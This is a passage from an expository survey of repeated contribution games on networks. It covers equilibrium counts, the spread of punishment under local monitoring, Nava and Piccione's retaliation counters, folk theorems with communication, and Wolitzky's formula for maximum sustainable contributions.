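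It is less clear whether the core and the first such group appear at exactly the same average degree. Bollobás, Kim and Verstraëte proved that the two degrees differ for γ = 3 and conjectured the same for every higher γ. Pretti and Weigt concluded from their calculations that they coincide when γ is 4 or more. Mitsche and colleagues narrowed the possible gap for large γ but did not settle the question. The difference matters little for the contribution game, because even for γ = 3 the two degrees are about 3.351 and 3.355.

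### How far one defection spreads

If a contributor defects, each of her partners is left with γ − 1 partners and stops contributing. Their other partners then stop too, and so on until everyone connected to her through partnerships has stopped. The damage therefore depends on the size of her connected group.

When a contributor defects with γ = 1, only her partner stops contributing. With γ = 2, her whole loop stops, while contributors in other loops continue. With γ = 3, each connected group has to reach the critical mass on its own. If the minimum share is 80% of all players, only one such group can exist, and a single defection ends all contributions. Even if the minimum were only 39%, there could be at most two groups, and a defection would end the contributions of at least 39% of all players.

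Loops can also be large, so a defection stays local for γ = 2 only in a limited sense. Dall'Asta and colleagues put the typical loop length in a sparse random network at the order of log N. But Marinari and Monasson, in *Circuits in random graphs*, note that the number of short loops does not grow in proportion to the network. On a random network of degree 4, the loops of six or fewer links contain only about 540 players on average, whether the network has ten thousand players or a million. An equilibrium with a substantial share of contributors must therefore rely mostly on longer loops. These can be very long in real networks. In a network of Internet connections analysed in *An algorithm for counting circuits*, the most common loop length is 1,555 links, so a defection on a loop of that length would stop 1,555 contributors.

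Dall'Asta and colleagues also argue that for γ of 3 or more, a number of players proportional to N must change to move from one equilibrium to another, whereas about log N changes are enough for smaller γ. They base this on work about locked problems, in which changing a single element of a solution never gives another solution. *Constraint satisfaction problems with isolated solutions are hard* (Zdeborová and Mézard, 2008) casts doubt on the argument. In the locked problems Zdeborová and Mézard studied on regular networks, solutions lie far apart when each variable is subject to three or more constraints. With only two constraints per variable, they expect solutions to be about log N changes apart. A partnership is a variable with only two constraints, since it affects only the two players it joins.

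In the four-player network, players can switch equilibria while everyone keeps contributing. In the loop 1–2–3–4, player 1's partners are 2 and 4. If the players replace the partnerships 1–2 and 3–4 with 1–3 and 2–4, everyone still has two partners. On a large network with γ = 3, there may be similar exchanges that involve few players. The equilibria would still be fragile, because players using trigger strategies stop contributing after a defection instead of looking for new partners.

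### Average degree, hubs and degree correlation

Contributing may cost more for players whose contributions benefit more neighbours. Dall'Asta and colleagues therefore also study costs proportional to a player's number of neighbours, X_i = x d_i, where x is the cost per neighbour. Full contribution raises everyone's payoff whenever x is below 1.

On Erdős–Rényi networks with x = 0.1 or 0.5, both the typical share of contributors and the number of equilibria grow with the average degree. Extra links give players more potential partners and more ways to combine them. *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011) found no significant effect of network shape on average contributions among 24 players in the laboratory.

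Players with more neighbours are also more likely to contribute. Dall'Asta and colleagues found this on a network of 5,000 players with degrees between 2 and 70, most of them low, and x = 0.05. One reason is that the number of partners a player needs is rounded up to a whole number. A player with two neighbours has a cost of 0.1 and a player with 19 has a cost of 0.95, but each needs only one partner. In an extreme example, a star with four leaves where everyone's cost is below 1, the centre and one leaf contribute in each equilibrium with contributions, so the centre contributes in all four of these equilibria and each leaf in only one.

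The equilibria also depend on who is linked to whom. Starting from a similar network with x = 0.1, Dall'Asta and colleagues exchanged links to make well-connected players more likely to be neighbours. This raised both the number of equilibria and the typical share of contributors. When they instead linked well-connected players mainly to poorly connected ones, equilibria with a high share of contributors could disappear. The star illustrates the reason, since every leaf needs the centre as a partner but the centre can have only one.

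Contributions become impossible at a cost well below the benefit. On Erdős–Rényi networks with an average degree of 4, Dall'Asta and colleagues find that s(ρ) is negative at every share once x exceeds about 0.79. At x = 0.8, a player with one to four neighbours needs all of them as partners, because 0.8 times her degree rounds up to her degree. About three fifths of players are in this position, and none of them can contribute if even one neighbour defects. But a neighbour with five links can have only four partners, so she cannot accept everyone who needs her.

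This threshold exists because threats must be credible, not because of the payoffs. If all players saw all actions, grim trigger would sustain full contribution at x = 0.8 for any δ of at least 0.8. The collaborative equilibria disappear because some players would have more partners than they need and would not punish a partner who defected.

### Assumptions behind the counts

The estimates for large networks assume replica symmetry, a term from physics. Roughly, this means that all equilibria belong to one statistically uniform collection, in which the state of one part of the network is only weakly related to the state of distant parts. If the equilibria fall into many separate clusters, the estimates can be wrong. Dall'Asta and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is not always correct and that their equations were not stable in every case. Pretti and Weigt tested it for groups with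 three partners on Erdős–Rényi networks and found no sign of failure, but Gao points out that their evidence is numerical.

The counts may also be too high because they include subgraphs where contributions collapse if players anticipate indirect defections, such as the two triangles that share a player. In the 2012 slides, Dall'Asta and colleagues therefore describe their estimates as upper bounds. They are most concerned about networks with a few highly connected players, because removing one of these players is most likely to split a group.

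Even when many equilibria exist, finding one can be difficult. Fast methods exist for pairs and loops. When γ is 3 or more, deciding whether a network contains a suitable subgraph is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the network. NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and typical ones may be much easier. Dall'Asta and colleagues found equilibria with γ = 3 on a network of 40 players by repeatedly running belief propagation and fixing some of the partnerships. But their program used information about the whole network, whereas a player who knows only her neighbours would have to coordinate with players she doesn't know.

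The number of equilibria also doesn't show which one people will play. A share of 94% is typical only in that most equilibria are close to it when each counts equally. In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues treat the choice between cooperative and uncooperative equilibria as depending on what players believe others will do. Universal defection is one of a vast number of equilibria, but it is the only one that players can adopt without first settling who partners with whom.

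## Punishment when players see only their neighbours

Under local monitoring, each player observes only her neighbours' actions. If a neighbour stops contributing, the player cannot tell whether that neighbour is cheating or is punishing somebody further away. When she stops contributing in response, her other neighbours cannot tell why either. A punishment can therefore spread to players who never saw the original defection, and each of them needs a reason to pass it on.

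### One action for all neighbours

If players could choose separately whether to contribute to each neighbour, and paid for each contribution, every link would be a separate two-player game in which both players saw everything that happened. On a ring where a contribution to one neighbour costs 0.25, grim trigger on each link would sustain full contribution at any δ of at least 0.25. A player could punish one neighbour without losing anything in her game with the other. Nava (2015) notes in the survey chapter *Repeated Games and Networks* that a folk theorem follows trivially for games of this kind.

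In the local contribution game, a player's action reaches all her neighbours at once, so the centre of a star would not carry out a grim trigger against a single leaf. Punishment also spreads, because a player who withholds her contribution from a cheat withholds it from her innocent neighbours too, and she looks like a cheat to them.

### Defection on a ring

Five players form a ring, each with a contribution cost of 0.5, and all of them use grim trigger against their own neighbours. If player 1 defects in round 0, players 2 and 5 stop contributing in round 1, and players 3 and 4 stop in round 2. Game theorists call this spread of defection contagion. Player 1 loses both neighbours' contributions after one round, just as she would if every player could see all the others, so she still contributes if the discount factor δ is at least 0.25.

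It is less clear that player 2 would pass the punishment on. Suppose she sees player 1 defect for the first time in round 2, while player 3 is still contributing. Her best reply depends on who defected first.

- **Player 1 started it.** Defection also spreads the other way round the ring and reaches player 3 in round 5. If player 2 stops in round 3, player 3 stops in round 4. If player 2 waits one more round, she pays 0.5 and receives player 3's contribution in round 4. Waiting is worthwhile if δ is above 0.5.
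- **Player 5 started it in round 1.** Player 4 then stopped in round 2, at the same time as player 1, and player 3 will stop in round 3 whatever player 2 does. Another contribution would cost player 2 0.5 and bring her nothing.

At δ = 0.8, she should wait if she believes the probability that player 1 started it is above 62.5%. Her best choice therefore depends on her belief about events on the far side of the ring as well as on the payoffs. Sequential equilibrium requires such beliefs to be consistent with the strategies, and each player to act optimally given her beliefs.

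Shorter punishments create another difficulty, because one missed punishment can keep defection going indefinitely. Suppose players punish an unprovoked defection by defecting once and then contributing again. If player 1 defects once, the punishments spread round both sides of the ring until players 3 and 4 defect in the same round. Neither then punishes the other, and the defections stop. But if player 2 fails to punish the first defection, the punishments spread round only the other side. Players 5, 4, 3 and 2 defect in turn, player 1 then punishes player 2, and the cycle repeats, with each player defecting every fifth round.

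### Translating the contribution game

In *Efficiency in repeated games with local interaction and uncertain local monitoring*, Nava and Piccione (2014) looked for strategies that overcome these difficulties. In their model, each player knows who her neighbours are but doesn't know the rest of the network. She either cooperates with all her neighbours or defects against all of them, and her payoff is the sum of what she gets on each link. She gets 1 if both cooperate, 0 if both defect, 1 + g if she defects against a cooperator, and −l if she cooperates with a defector. They assume that g is positive, so that defecting is tempting, and that g − l is below 1, so that mutual cooperation gives the pair the highest total.

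The local contribution game on a regular network, where everyone has d neighbours, fits this model if we spread a player's cost X evenly over her links, so that each link bears x = X/d, and divide all payoffs by 1 − x.

| On one link | Contribution game | After dividing by 1 − x |
|---|---|---|
| Both contribute | 1 − x | 1 |
| Only the neighbour contributes | 1 | 1 + g |
| Only the player contributes | −x | −l |
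| Neither contributes | 0 | 0 |

This gives g = l = x/(1 − x). On a ring with a cost of 0.5, x is 0.25 and both g and l are 1/3. Since g − l is 0, the assumptions hold whenever the cost is below the degree. On an irregular network, x differs between players, but Nava and Piccione's results still apply if the assumptions hold on every link.

### Keeping count of owed defections

In Nava and Piccione's strategies, each link has two counters, k_ij and k_ji, where k_ij is the number of defections that player i owes on her link with player j. Both players can work out the counters from what has happened between them, so they always agree on the values. A player defects if she owes a defection to any neighbour and contributes otherwise.

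In the simplest version, each counter k_ij, the number of defections i owes j, starts at 0. If one player defects when neither owes anything, the other owes one defection. She settles this debt by defecting while the first player contributes. If she contributes instead, both players owe one more defection. When both owe defections, both debts fall only if both players defect in the same round. These rules keep k_ij − k_ji equal to the number of times j has defected minus the number of times i has.

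The table shows who defects on the ring of five after player 1 defects in round 0. In the right-hand column, player 2 contributes by mistake in round 1, and everyone follows the rules afterwards.

| Round | Player 2 answers | Player 2 fails to answer in round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 and 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 and 4 | 1, 2 and 4 |
| 3 | nobody | 2, 3 and 5 |
| 4 | nobody | 3 and 4 |
| 5 | nobody | nobody |

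With the mistake, contributions resume two rounds later than without it. Every player has defected once in the middle column and twice in the right-hand one. Nava and Piccione call such retaliation balanced. The extra debt that players 1 and 2 incur after the mistake sends a second defection round the ring in the direction the first one missed, which stops defections from circling endlessly.

Balanced retaliation dies out on every network, after any history. Once no link has debts on both sides, a player whose neighbour has defected more often than she has owes that neighbour the difference. Whoever has defected most often owes nothing, so she contributes and her total stops rising. Anyone with a lower total than a neighbour keeps defecting until she catches up. In a connected network, all players eventually reach the same total, and from then on everybody contributes. Nava and Piccione's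 proof also follows the players who have defected most often, whom they call sources because defections spread from them.

The players also want to follow these rules if δ = 1, meaning that they do not discount and care only about their long-run average payoff. Any finite number of bad rounds then has no effect on that average. A player who keeps cheating doesn't gain either, because each time she defects against a contributing neighbour, she later has to contribute while that neighbour defects. In the contribution game, she gets 1 and then −x on that link, a total of 1 − x over two rounds in which she could have had 2(1 − x). Since this is true on every network, the strategies are a sequential equilibrium whatever the players believe about the parts of the network they can't see.

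### Why a large star defeats balanced retaliation

When players discount future payoffs, a player whose debt requires many defections can be better off not carrying them out. For example, in a star with four leaves where everyone's cost is 0.5, if one leaf has defected for ten rounds while the centre kept contributing, the rules require the centre to defect 11 times. She would receive the other three leaves' contributions in the first of those rounds, round 0, but they would then defect in response and would not all contribute again until round 12.

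If she ignores the debt and keeps contributing, the three leaves keep contributing too, and she gets 2.5 per round forever. Honouring the debt would eventually raise this to 3.5, but only after a long stretch in which she gets little, so she gains from it only if δ is at least about 0.95. If the leaf had defected for 100 rounds, δ would have to be at least about 0.995.

In Nava and Piccione's example of a large star network, the strategies must be best replies after every history, however implausible. A leaf could have defected for any number of rounds, so no single discount factor δ below 1 is high enough for all these histories.

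### At most two owed defections

For players who discount, Nava and Piccione cap the number of defections a player can owe at two, however long she has failed to play as required. If a player defects when neither she nor her neighbour owes any defections, the neighbour then owes two. The offender contributes while the neighbour makes these defections, and then both contribute again. If the neighbour fails to defect when she should, the offender comes to owe as many defections as the neighbour does, and they must then defect together.

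On the same star, suppose that one leaf defects and the centre defects in response. Over the next four rounds, the centre gets 4, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. She gets 4 in the first of these rounds because all four leaves contribute. The leaf that defected is making up for its defection, and the others have not yet seen anyone defect. The innocent leaves then defect against her until they have settled their own debts. From the fifth round on, she gets 3.5 again.

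She is most reluctant to punish if she has already let a defection pass, so that she and the guilty leaf each owe two. Punishing then gives her 3, 0, 0.5 and 0.5 before she returns to 3.5, while ignoring the leaf gives her 2.5 forever. She prefers to punish if δ is at least about 0.87, whether she has ignored one defection or many. Under grim trigger, she would not punish a leaf at any δ above 1/6. The capped version works because she can get all her neighbours to cooperate again after a few rounds. The δ she needs still grows with her degree, and is about 0.997 with a hundred leaves.

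Two defections are necessary because a player could otherwise profit by delaying a defection. Suppose she is due to defect against Ann in the same round that Bea is due to defect against her. If she contributes in that round and defects in the next, Bea's punishment of her is over at once, and she then defects against both neighbours when Bea is contributing again. Bea treats this as a new offence, but a single defection in reply may not be enough to deter it.

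If the network has no loops, the capped strategies are a sequential equilibrium when players are sufficiently patient. After any mistake, defections spread outwards until they reach players with no other neighbours, and full contribution returns within 3n rounds, where n is the number of players.

### Beliefs that keep punishment local

When the network has loops, a player might expect a defection to travel around a loop and return to her, and her best reply would depend on when she expected it. Nava and Piccione avoid this problem by giving players beliefs under which defections never return. They assume that players' initial beliefs have full support, meaning that every possible network has positive probability. In particular, any neighbour might have no other neighbours.

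Sequential equilibrium requires players to explain unexpected actions as small mistakes, but it leaves open which mistakes are most likely. Nava and Piccione assume that a player with one neighbour is far more likely to make a mistake than a player with several. Someone who sees an unprovoked defection then concludes that the defector has no other neighbours through whom defection could spread and return to her. She reasons as if the network had no loops, and the capped strategies are again a sequential equilibrium for patient players. The strategies are the same for all full-support beliefs, and each player needs to know only her own neighbours. In the contribution game, the argument also requires a player with a single neighbour to be willing to contribute, so the cost must be below 1 or rise with a player's degree.

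The drawback is that contributions may not resume everywhere, although each player believes that they will resume within two rounds. In the ring of five, if player 1 defects once and everyone else follows the capped rules, all players are contributing again by round 5. If player 2 also fails to respond in round 1, and everybody follows the rules from then on, only players 3 and 4 are still defecting by round 6. But player 3 is now defecting because of her debt to player 4. She owes player 2 nothing, so player 2 counts this as a new offence and the punishment starts round the ring again.

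In round 12, players 1 to 4 each owe the next player, and player 5 owes player 1. Everyone defects to settle their debt. But when only one side is in debt, a defection counts towards the debt only if the other side contributes in that round, and nobody does. All five therefore defect forever, although they have made only two mistakes between them.

Player 1 meanwhile sees player 2 defect in every round, even though player 2 owes her nothing. Under the beliefs that Nava and Piccione assign her, she must think that player 2 has no other neighbours and that a hundred such defections are a hundred separate mistakes. This is consistent with the definition of sequential equilibrium, but a real person would probably suspect long before the hundredth defection that the cause lay elsewhere in the network.

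### Milder triggers

Players who know that they are on a ring cannot hold those beliefs, but a different method works for the contribution game on regular networks. Ellison introduced it in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994), which studies people who meet a random stranger in each round. The method addresses a problem with grim trigger, which can be so harsh that patient players would rather keep contributing after a defection than help spread the punishment.

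On the ring with a cost of 0.5, players contribute under grim trigger if δ is at least 0.25, and they punish if δ is at most 0.5. Within that range, they punish regardless of what they believe about the rest of the ring, because one more contribution costs 0.5 and can preserve at most one neighbour's contribution in the next round. If contributing costs X and each player has d neighbours, the range is X/d to X/(d − 1).

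Players whose δ is 0.9 are too patient for this, but they can lower their effective discount factor by dividing the rounds among ten separate games. Rounds 0, 10, 20 and so on belong to one game, rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on to another, and likewise for the rest. Players use grim trigger within each game and ignore what happens in the others. Consecutive moves in a game are ten rounds apart, so its discount factor is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, which lies in the required range. *Efficiency in Repeated Two-Action Games with Local Monitoring* (Nava and Piccione, 2011) uses this method to show that sufficiently patient players can sustain full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma whatever they believe about the network, provided that payoffs and discount factors are the same for everyone.

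The proviso excludes some games. On the star with four leaves and a common cost of 0.5, no way of dividing the rounds works, because the leaves contribute only if δ is at least 1/2, while the centre stops punishing when δ reaches 1/6. If the centre's cost were 2 and each leaf's stayed at 0.5, the method would work for every δ between 1/2 and 2/3.

Mistakes also do permanent damage. With ten separate games, if a player on the ring defects by accident in round 3, players soon stop contributing in rounds 13, 23, 33 and so on. This lowers each player's long-run average payoff from 1.5 to 1.35. Nine more accidents, one in each of the other games, would reduce it to zero.

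### Recovering from mistakes

Even when a punishment lasts a fixed number of rounds, neighbours may disagree about when it should end. Suppose player 2 is between players 1 and 3 on a line. Player 1 defected and expects player 2 to punish for two rounds and then cooperate again. Player 3 saw only player 2's defections, so she may expect something else in the round when player 2 is due to resume cooperating. If so, player 2 cannot satisfy both neighbours, because she must choose the same action for both, and the one she disappoints may start a new punishment.

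Xue (2006), in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Local Interaction*, constructed an equilibrium in which full cooperation returns after a finite number of rounds, whatever has happened before. In this equilibrium, players assign all probability to the simplest explanation of what they have seen. According to Nava, the result applies to line networks, where defections die out at the ends.

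Another remedy is to let neighbours talk. *Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game with local interaction* (2014) shows that messages between neighbours can resolve their differing expectations, so that cooperation resumes after any history without an announcement to the whole group. Nava describes this result as applying to networks without loops.

*Public randomization in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game with local interaction* (Cho, 2011) uses public random draws for networks with loops. On the ring, for example, suppose that a public coin toss before each round decides whether all punishments continue or everyone starts afresh. At δ = 0.9, a punishment in the next round counts for 0.45, because it has only an even chance of taking place. This is between 0.25 and 0.5, so players are willing both to contribute and to punish. A mistake disrupts contributions for only about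 two rounds on average. The draw must reach all players at once, which is a strong assumption when they can see only their neighbours' actions.

### Folk theorems with local information

Players may have to learn who deviated, so that they can punish her specifically, in order to sustain every outcome that a folk theorem covers in every kind of game. Most theorems of this type therefore let players communicate. The theorems differ in what players observe, whom they can talk to and whether they can lie.

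Ben-Porath and Kahneman (1996) let players make public announcements about what they and their neighbours did. Nava explains that each player then needs at least two observers, so that the group can detect and punish contradictory reports. If players do not discount future payoffs, one observer is enough. Renault and Tomala (1998) allowed no announcements, but they assumed no discounting and required only a Nash equilibrium. Players can then send messages coded in their actions for any finite number of rounds without lowering their overall payoffs.

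Kinateder assumed that players pass on news truthfully. Under this assumption, a folk theorem holds on any connected network, because sufficiently patient players do not mind waiting for the news to reach them.

Laclau studied players who observe only their own payoffs. In the contribution game, such a player would know how many neighbours had contributed but not which ones. *A folk theorem for repeated games played on a network* (Laclau, 2012) lets players send private messages to their neighbours and proves a folk theorem for Nash equilibrium. *Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Laclau, 2012) lets players send private or public messages to anyone. It uses perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a close relative of sequential equilibrium, so play must be optimal after deviations as well.

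The theorem for players who can message anyone holds if and only if no two players have the same neighbours, not counting each other. On the ring of five, for example, if player 1's payoff drops by 1, either player 2 or player 5 has defected. Player 3 is a neighbour of player 2 but not of player 5, so she can identify the defector by reporting whether her payoff dropped too. If she lies, the strategies require the defector to confess. The condition fails on a star, because all the leaves have the centre as their only neighbour. No other player is linked to one leaf but not another, so no one can tell which leaf defected. The condition also fails when all players are linked to one another.

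When players observe only their neighbours' actions and can send messages only to their neighbours, the condition for a folk theorem is that the network be 2-connected. Laclau (2012) proved this for four players in *Local Communication in Repeated Games with Local Monitoring*, and Benso extended it to any number of players, with somewhat more flexible messages. The result in Laohakunakorn (2022), *A Nash Threats Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Local Monitoring*, needs neither messages nor conditions on the network, but it applies only to players who do not discount future payoffs.

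| Result | Players observe | Communication | Discounting | Equilibrium | Network condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Porath and Kahneman, 1996 | Neighbours' actions | Public announcements | δ near 1 | Sequential | Everyone has at least two observers |
| Renault and Tomala, 1998 | Neighbours' actions | Only through actions | None | Nash | 2-connected |
| Kinateder, 2006 | Neighbours' actions, others' with a delay | Truthful, one link per round | δ near 1 | Sequential | Connected |
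| Laclau, messages to neighbours | Own payoff | Private | δ near 1 | Nash | A necessary and sufficient condition on the links |
| Laclau, messages to anyone | Own payoff | Private or public | δ near 1 | Perfect Bayesian | No two players have the same other neighbours |
| Benso, 2025 | Neighbours' actions | To any group of neighbours | δ near 1 | Perfect Bayesian | 2-connected |
| Laohakunakorn, 2022 | Neighbours' actions | None | None | Sequential | None, for payoffs above a single-round equilibrium |

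### A player who controls the news

A network is 2-connected if removing any one player leaves the others connected. For networks of at least three players, this is equivalent to every two players lying on a common loop. With four players, only three networks qualify: the ring, the ring with one diagonal added, and the network in which everyone is linked to everyone else.

For example, in a network of two triangles, 1–2–4 and 1–3–5, which share player 1, players 3 and 5 can hear of a deviation by player 2 only from player 1. She can withhold the news to avoid taking part in a punishment, or she can invent a deviation. In Benso's equilibrium, players receive a reward after punishing somebody, so a false accusation could be profitable. Players 3 and 5 cannot distinguish a true report about player 2 from a false one.

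A link between players 4 and 5 solves the problem. Player 4 sees what player 2 does and can tell player 5 directly, so player 1 can no longer suppress the news. If player 1 invents a deviation, player 4 does not confirm it. This argument covers only one deviator at a time, as is usual in equilibrium analysis. The link would not protect the group if players 1 and 4 lied together.

Two routes are not quite enough, because a player who receives two conflicting messages must still work out which is false. Benso and Laclau therefore attach a fresh random number to each message. A player who reports that her neighbour lied must quote the number that came with the lie, which someone who never received that message could only guess.

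No tree with three or more players is 2-connected, since removing a player with two neighbours always splits it. Yet trees are the networks on which capped retaliation recovers from every mistake. Players in the contribution game do not need to know who cheated, because their only punishment is to withhold contributions, and they can do this to whichever neighbour has just defected. Loops help players check reports of cheating, but they also allow defections to spread back to where they started.

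### Any network, if players do not discount

Laohakunakorn's theorem applies to games in which players affect and observe only their neighbours. It covers every payoff vector that players can produce by alternating between outcomes in fixed proportions, such as playing one outcome in nine of every 20 rounds, as long as each player gets more than in some single-round equilibrium. The local contribution game's only single-round equilibrium gives everyone 0, so players who do not discount future payoffs can sustain any such alternation that gives every player a positive payoff, on any network and without talking.

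This includes the arrangement in which, on the star with four leaves and a cost of 1.5, the centre always contributes and each leaf contributes 45% of the time. When everyone sees all actions, the players can sustain it if δ is at least 0.83. Without discounting, they can also sustain it when the leaves see only the centre.

Laohakunakorn also shows that with discounting, no such theorem can hold without further restrictions on the payoffs or the network. This is consistent with Nava and Piccione's result, even though their players discount and still cooperate fully on networks of every shape. A folk theorem covers every game and every payoff vector in the permitted range, so a single unattainable payoff vector in a single game refutes it. Nava and Piccione restrict the payoffs by considering only games with two actions in which mutual cooperation is best for each pair, and they sustain only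 one outcome, everyone cooperating in every round. Their counters would count a leaf's planned rest as an offence, so their result does not extend to the 45% arrangement on the star.

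## How much contribution a given level of patience supports

Folk theorems describe what players can sustain when δ is close to 1. In many groups, however, patience is fixed and people can vary how much they contribute, as when a villager can give the local school an hour of work or a week. Wolitzky studies how large these contributions can be at a given δ. On a fixed network, the answer is a formula simple enough to solve by hand.

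### Contributions of any size

In each round, every player i chooses a contribution x_i, which can be zero or any positive amount. It costs her x_i and gives each of her neighbours f(x_i), so her payoff in that round is

Σ f(x_j) − x_i,

where the sum runs over her neighbours j. A contribution of zero is worth nothing, and larger contributions are worth more, but with diminishing returns. As in the local contribution game, a contribution benefits only the contributor's neighbours, so contributing nothing is dominant in a single round. Players see what their neighbours contribute and nothing else, and they all have the same δ.

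Suppose players use grim trigger, with an agreed amount for each of them. A player who stops saves x_i in every round from now on. Her neighbours stop one round later, so from the next round on she loses everything they were giving her. She is therefore willing to contribute as long as x_i is no more than δ Σ f(x_j). At the largest contributions the players can sustain together, this holds with equality for everyone:

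x_i = δ Σ f(x_j).

If each contribution were worth exactly 1 to a neighbour, the condition would be x_i ≤ δd_i, the grim-trigger condition from the basic game.

The equation also holds when everyone contributes nothing, but Wolitzky's theorem is about the largest solution. No player contributes more on average in any equilibrium than this solution specifies, and one grim-trigger equilibrium reaches the maximum for all players at once.

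### Why no other strategy does better

Suppose the network is a ring, f(x) is the square root of x, δ is 0.5, and we know only that nobody ever contributes more than 16. Each player then receives at most 4 from each neighbour, or 8 in total. If she stops contributing, she loses at most this amount in every round from the next one on, a discounted average loss of 0.5 × 8 = 4 per round. So she never contributes more than 4. Each player then receives at most 2 from each neighbour, so by the same reasoning nobody contributes more than 2. Repeating the step lowers the limit to 1.41, then 1.19, and so on towards 1, which is the formula's solution.

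The limit falls for everyone because contributions in this game are strategic complements, so a player is willing to contribute more when her neighbours contribute more. In the single-round effort game, contributions were strategic substitutes.

This argument is incomplete if contributions change over time, since a player who expects to contribute less later will contribute more now. Wolitzky therefore applies the limit to each player's discounted average contribution from the current round on. Varying the amounts doesn't help, because with diminishing returns a varying contribution is worth no more to a neighbour than a steady one with the same average.

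The theorem relies on these diminishing returns. If f(x) were x, players on a ring with a δ of at least 0.5 could sustain contributions of any size. The theorem also requires that the benefit from one neighbour not depend on what another neighbour contributes. If two neighbours' contributions partly duplicated each other, players might do better by taking turns. The theorem therefore does not cover the effort game, where a player's benefit depends on the total effort within her reach.

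Grim trigger can also fall slightly short of the maximum contribution when players don't know who has observed whom. In an example with three players and a δ of 0.5, player 2 sees player 1's contribution only half of the time, and player 3 can't tell when player 2 has seen it. Grim trigger gets a contribution of 0.25 from player 1. Wolitzky's alternative scheme, in which players 2 and 3 sometimes raise their own contributions as a reward, gets 0.2505. The problem doesn't arise on a fixed network, because everyone knows who observes whom.

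### Players who are willing to punish

In the basic game, a player would often rather ignore a defection than lose her other neighbours' contributions. This problem does not arise when contributions are at the highest level that the players' patience supports. At that level, contributing once more lowers a player's payoff by exactly as much as she gains from keeping all her neighbours contributing for another round. If one neighbour has already stopped, contributing lowers her payoff by the same amount but can preserve only the other neighbours' contributions. She therefore stops too, whatever she believes about the rest of the network.

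On the ring with δ = 0.5, for example, everyone contributes 1. Contributing again normally preserves 2 units of benefit in the next round, which are worth 1 today. After one neighbour defects, it preserves at most 1 unit, worth 0.5 today, but still requires giving up 1.

On a star network, the group can raise the contribution it asks of the centre until she is just willing to make it. At that point, losing even one leaf makes her stop contributing.

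### Half the weight on the future is enough

Suppose everyone has d neighbours and f is again the square root. The formula becomes x = δd√x, so the maximum contribution is (δd)². The efficient contribution, which gives the group the highest total payoff, maximizes d√x − x and equals (d/2)². The two contributions are equal at δ = 0.5 for any d. When everyone makes the maximum contribution, each player's payoff is δ(1 − δ)d².

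| δ | Maximum on a ring | Payoff | Maximum at degree 4 | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 1.44 | 3.36 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 0.84 | 7.84 | 3.36 |
| 0.9 | 3.24 | 0.36 | 12.96 | 1.44 |

When δ is above 0.5, players can sustain contributions larger than is best for the group. At δ = 0.9, players on the ring who contributed the maximum sustainable amount would get about a third of what they would get by contributing 1 each.

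Requiring smaller contributions can again make players reluctant to punish. At degree 4, the efficient contribution is 4 and gives each neighbour 2. After one neighbour defects, a player who contributes again could preserve up to 6 units in the next round, which are worth more than the 4 contributed if δ is above 2/3. Players this patient may need a milder trigger, such as the one that divides the rounds among separate games. On the ring, players are willing to punish at any δ.

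### Why central players contribute more

On a star with eight leaves and a δ of 0.5, the centre contributes 4 and each leaf contributes 1. The centre gets a benefit of 1 from each leaf, so it is willing to contribute 0.5 × 8 = 4. Each leaf gets a benefit of 2 from the centre, so it is willing to contribute 0.5 × 2 = 1. The centre's payoff is 8 − 4 = 4, and each leaf's is 2 − 1 = 1.

The centre contributes most because she has the most to lose. In the single-round effort game, her neighbours' effort replaced her own, but here the group can take away each neighbour's contribution. She is still better off than the leaves, because a player's payoff at the maximum is (1 − δ) Σ f(x_j), which equals (1 − δ)/δ times that player's own contribution. At δ = 0.5, everyone's payoff equals their contribution.

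These amounts do not maximize the group's total payoff. The efficient contributions are 16 for the centre, who benefits eight people, and 0.25 for each leaf, who benefits one. The leaves contribute more than is efficient so that the centre will contribute as much as she does. If each leaf cut back to about 0.65, the centre would contribute only about 3.2, but the total payoff would rise from 12 to about 12.4.

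A player's contribution depends on how many neighbours she has and how much they contribute. On a line of five players with δ = 0.5, the end players contribute about 0.45, their neighbours 0.81 and the middle player 0.90. The middle player and the players beside her all have two neighbours, but she contributes more because both of her neighbours have two neighbours themselves, while each of the players beside her is next to an end player, who has only one.

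Wolitzky turns this into a measure of centrality. One player is more central than another if she has at least as many players within every distance, if those players in turn have at least as many around them, and so on. A more central player's maximum contribution is at least as high for every δ and f. For local goods, counting immediate neighbours at each step is enough. The measure leaves many pairs of players unranked, but the formula still gives their contributions once δ and f are known.

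### Adding and cutting links

A new link gives two players more to lose, so both are willing to contribute more. Their neighbours then receive more and are willing to contribute more as well, and the increase spreads through the network. If two of the eight leaves become neighbours, their maximum contributions rise from 1 to about 1.70, the centre's rises from 4 to 4.37, and those of the other six leaves rise from 1 to 1.05. Since payoffs are proportional to contributions at a given δ, everyone is better off.

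For the same reason, nobody gains by cutting a link. A player who cuts one loses that neighbour's contribution, and her remaining neighbours contribute less. If the centre of the star drops a leaf, her payoff falls from 4 to about 3.35, and the payoff of each of the seven remaining leaves falls from 1 to 0.91. If players can add links for free as well as cut them, the only stable network is the one that links every pair of players.

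### Players who differ in patience

These results assume that everyone is equally patient. If player i has her own discount factor δ_i, the grim-trigger condition becomes x_i = δ_i Σ f(x_j). Two linked players with a δ of 0.5 each contribute 0.25. If one has a δ of 0.9 and the other 0.1, the patient player contributes about 0.19 and the impatient one 0.04. Their average patience is the same as the first pair's, but their average contribution is less than half as large. The impatient player gives little, so the patient one loses little if cooperation ends. Haag and Lagunoff (2007) found a similar pattern in groups where everyone sees all actions. According to Nava, their results imply that groups whose members differ more in patience cooperate less on average.

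In an earlier paper, Haag and Lagunoff (2006) study which network a planner should choose for such a group when players either cooperate with all their neighbours or defect. If the planner knows how patient each person is, the best network has a cooperative core of patient players and an uncooperative fringe of impatient ones. The fringe players are linked to members of the core, who cooperate with one another and tolerate the fringe players' free riding.

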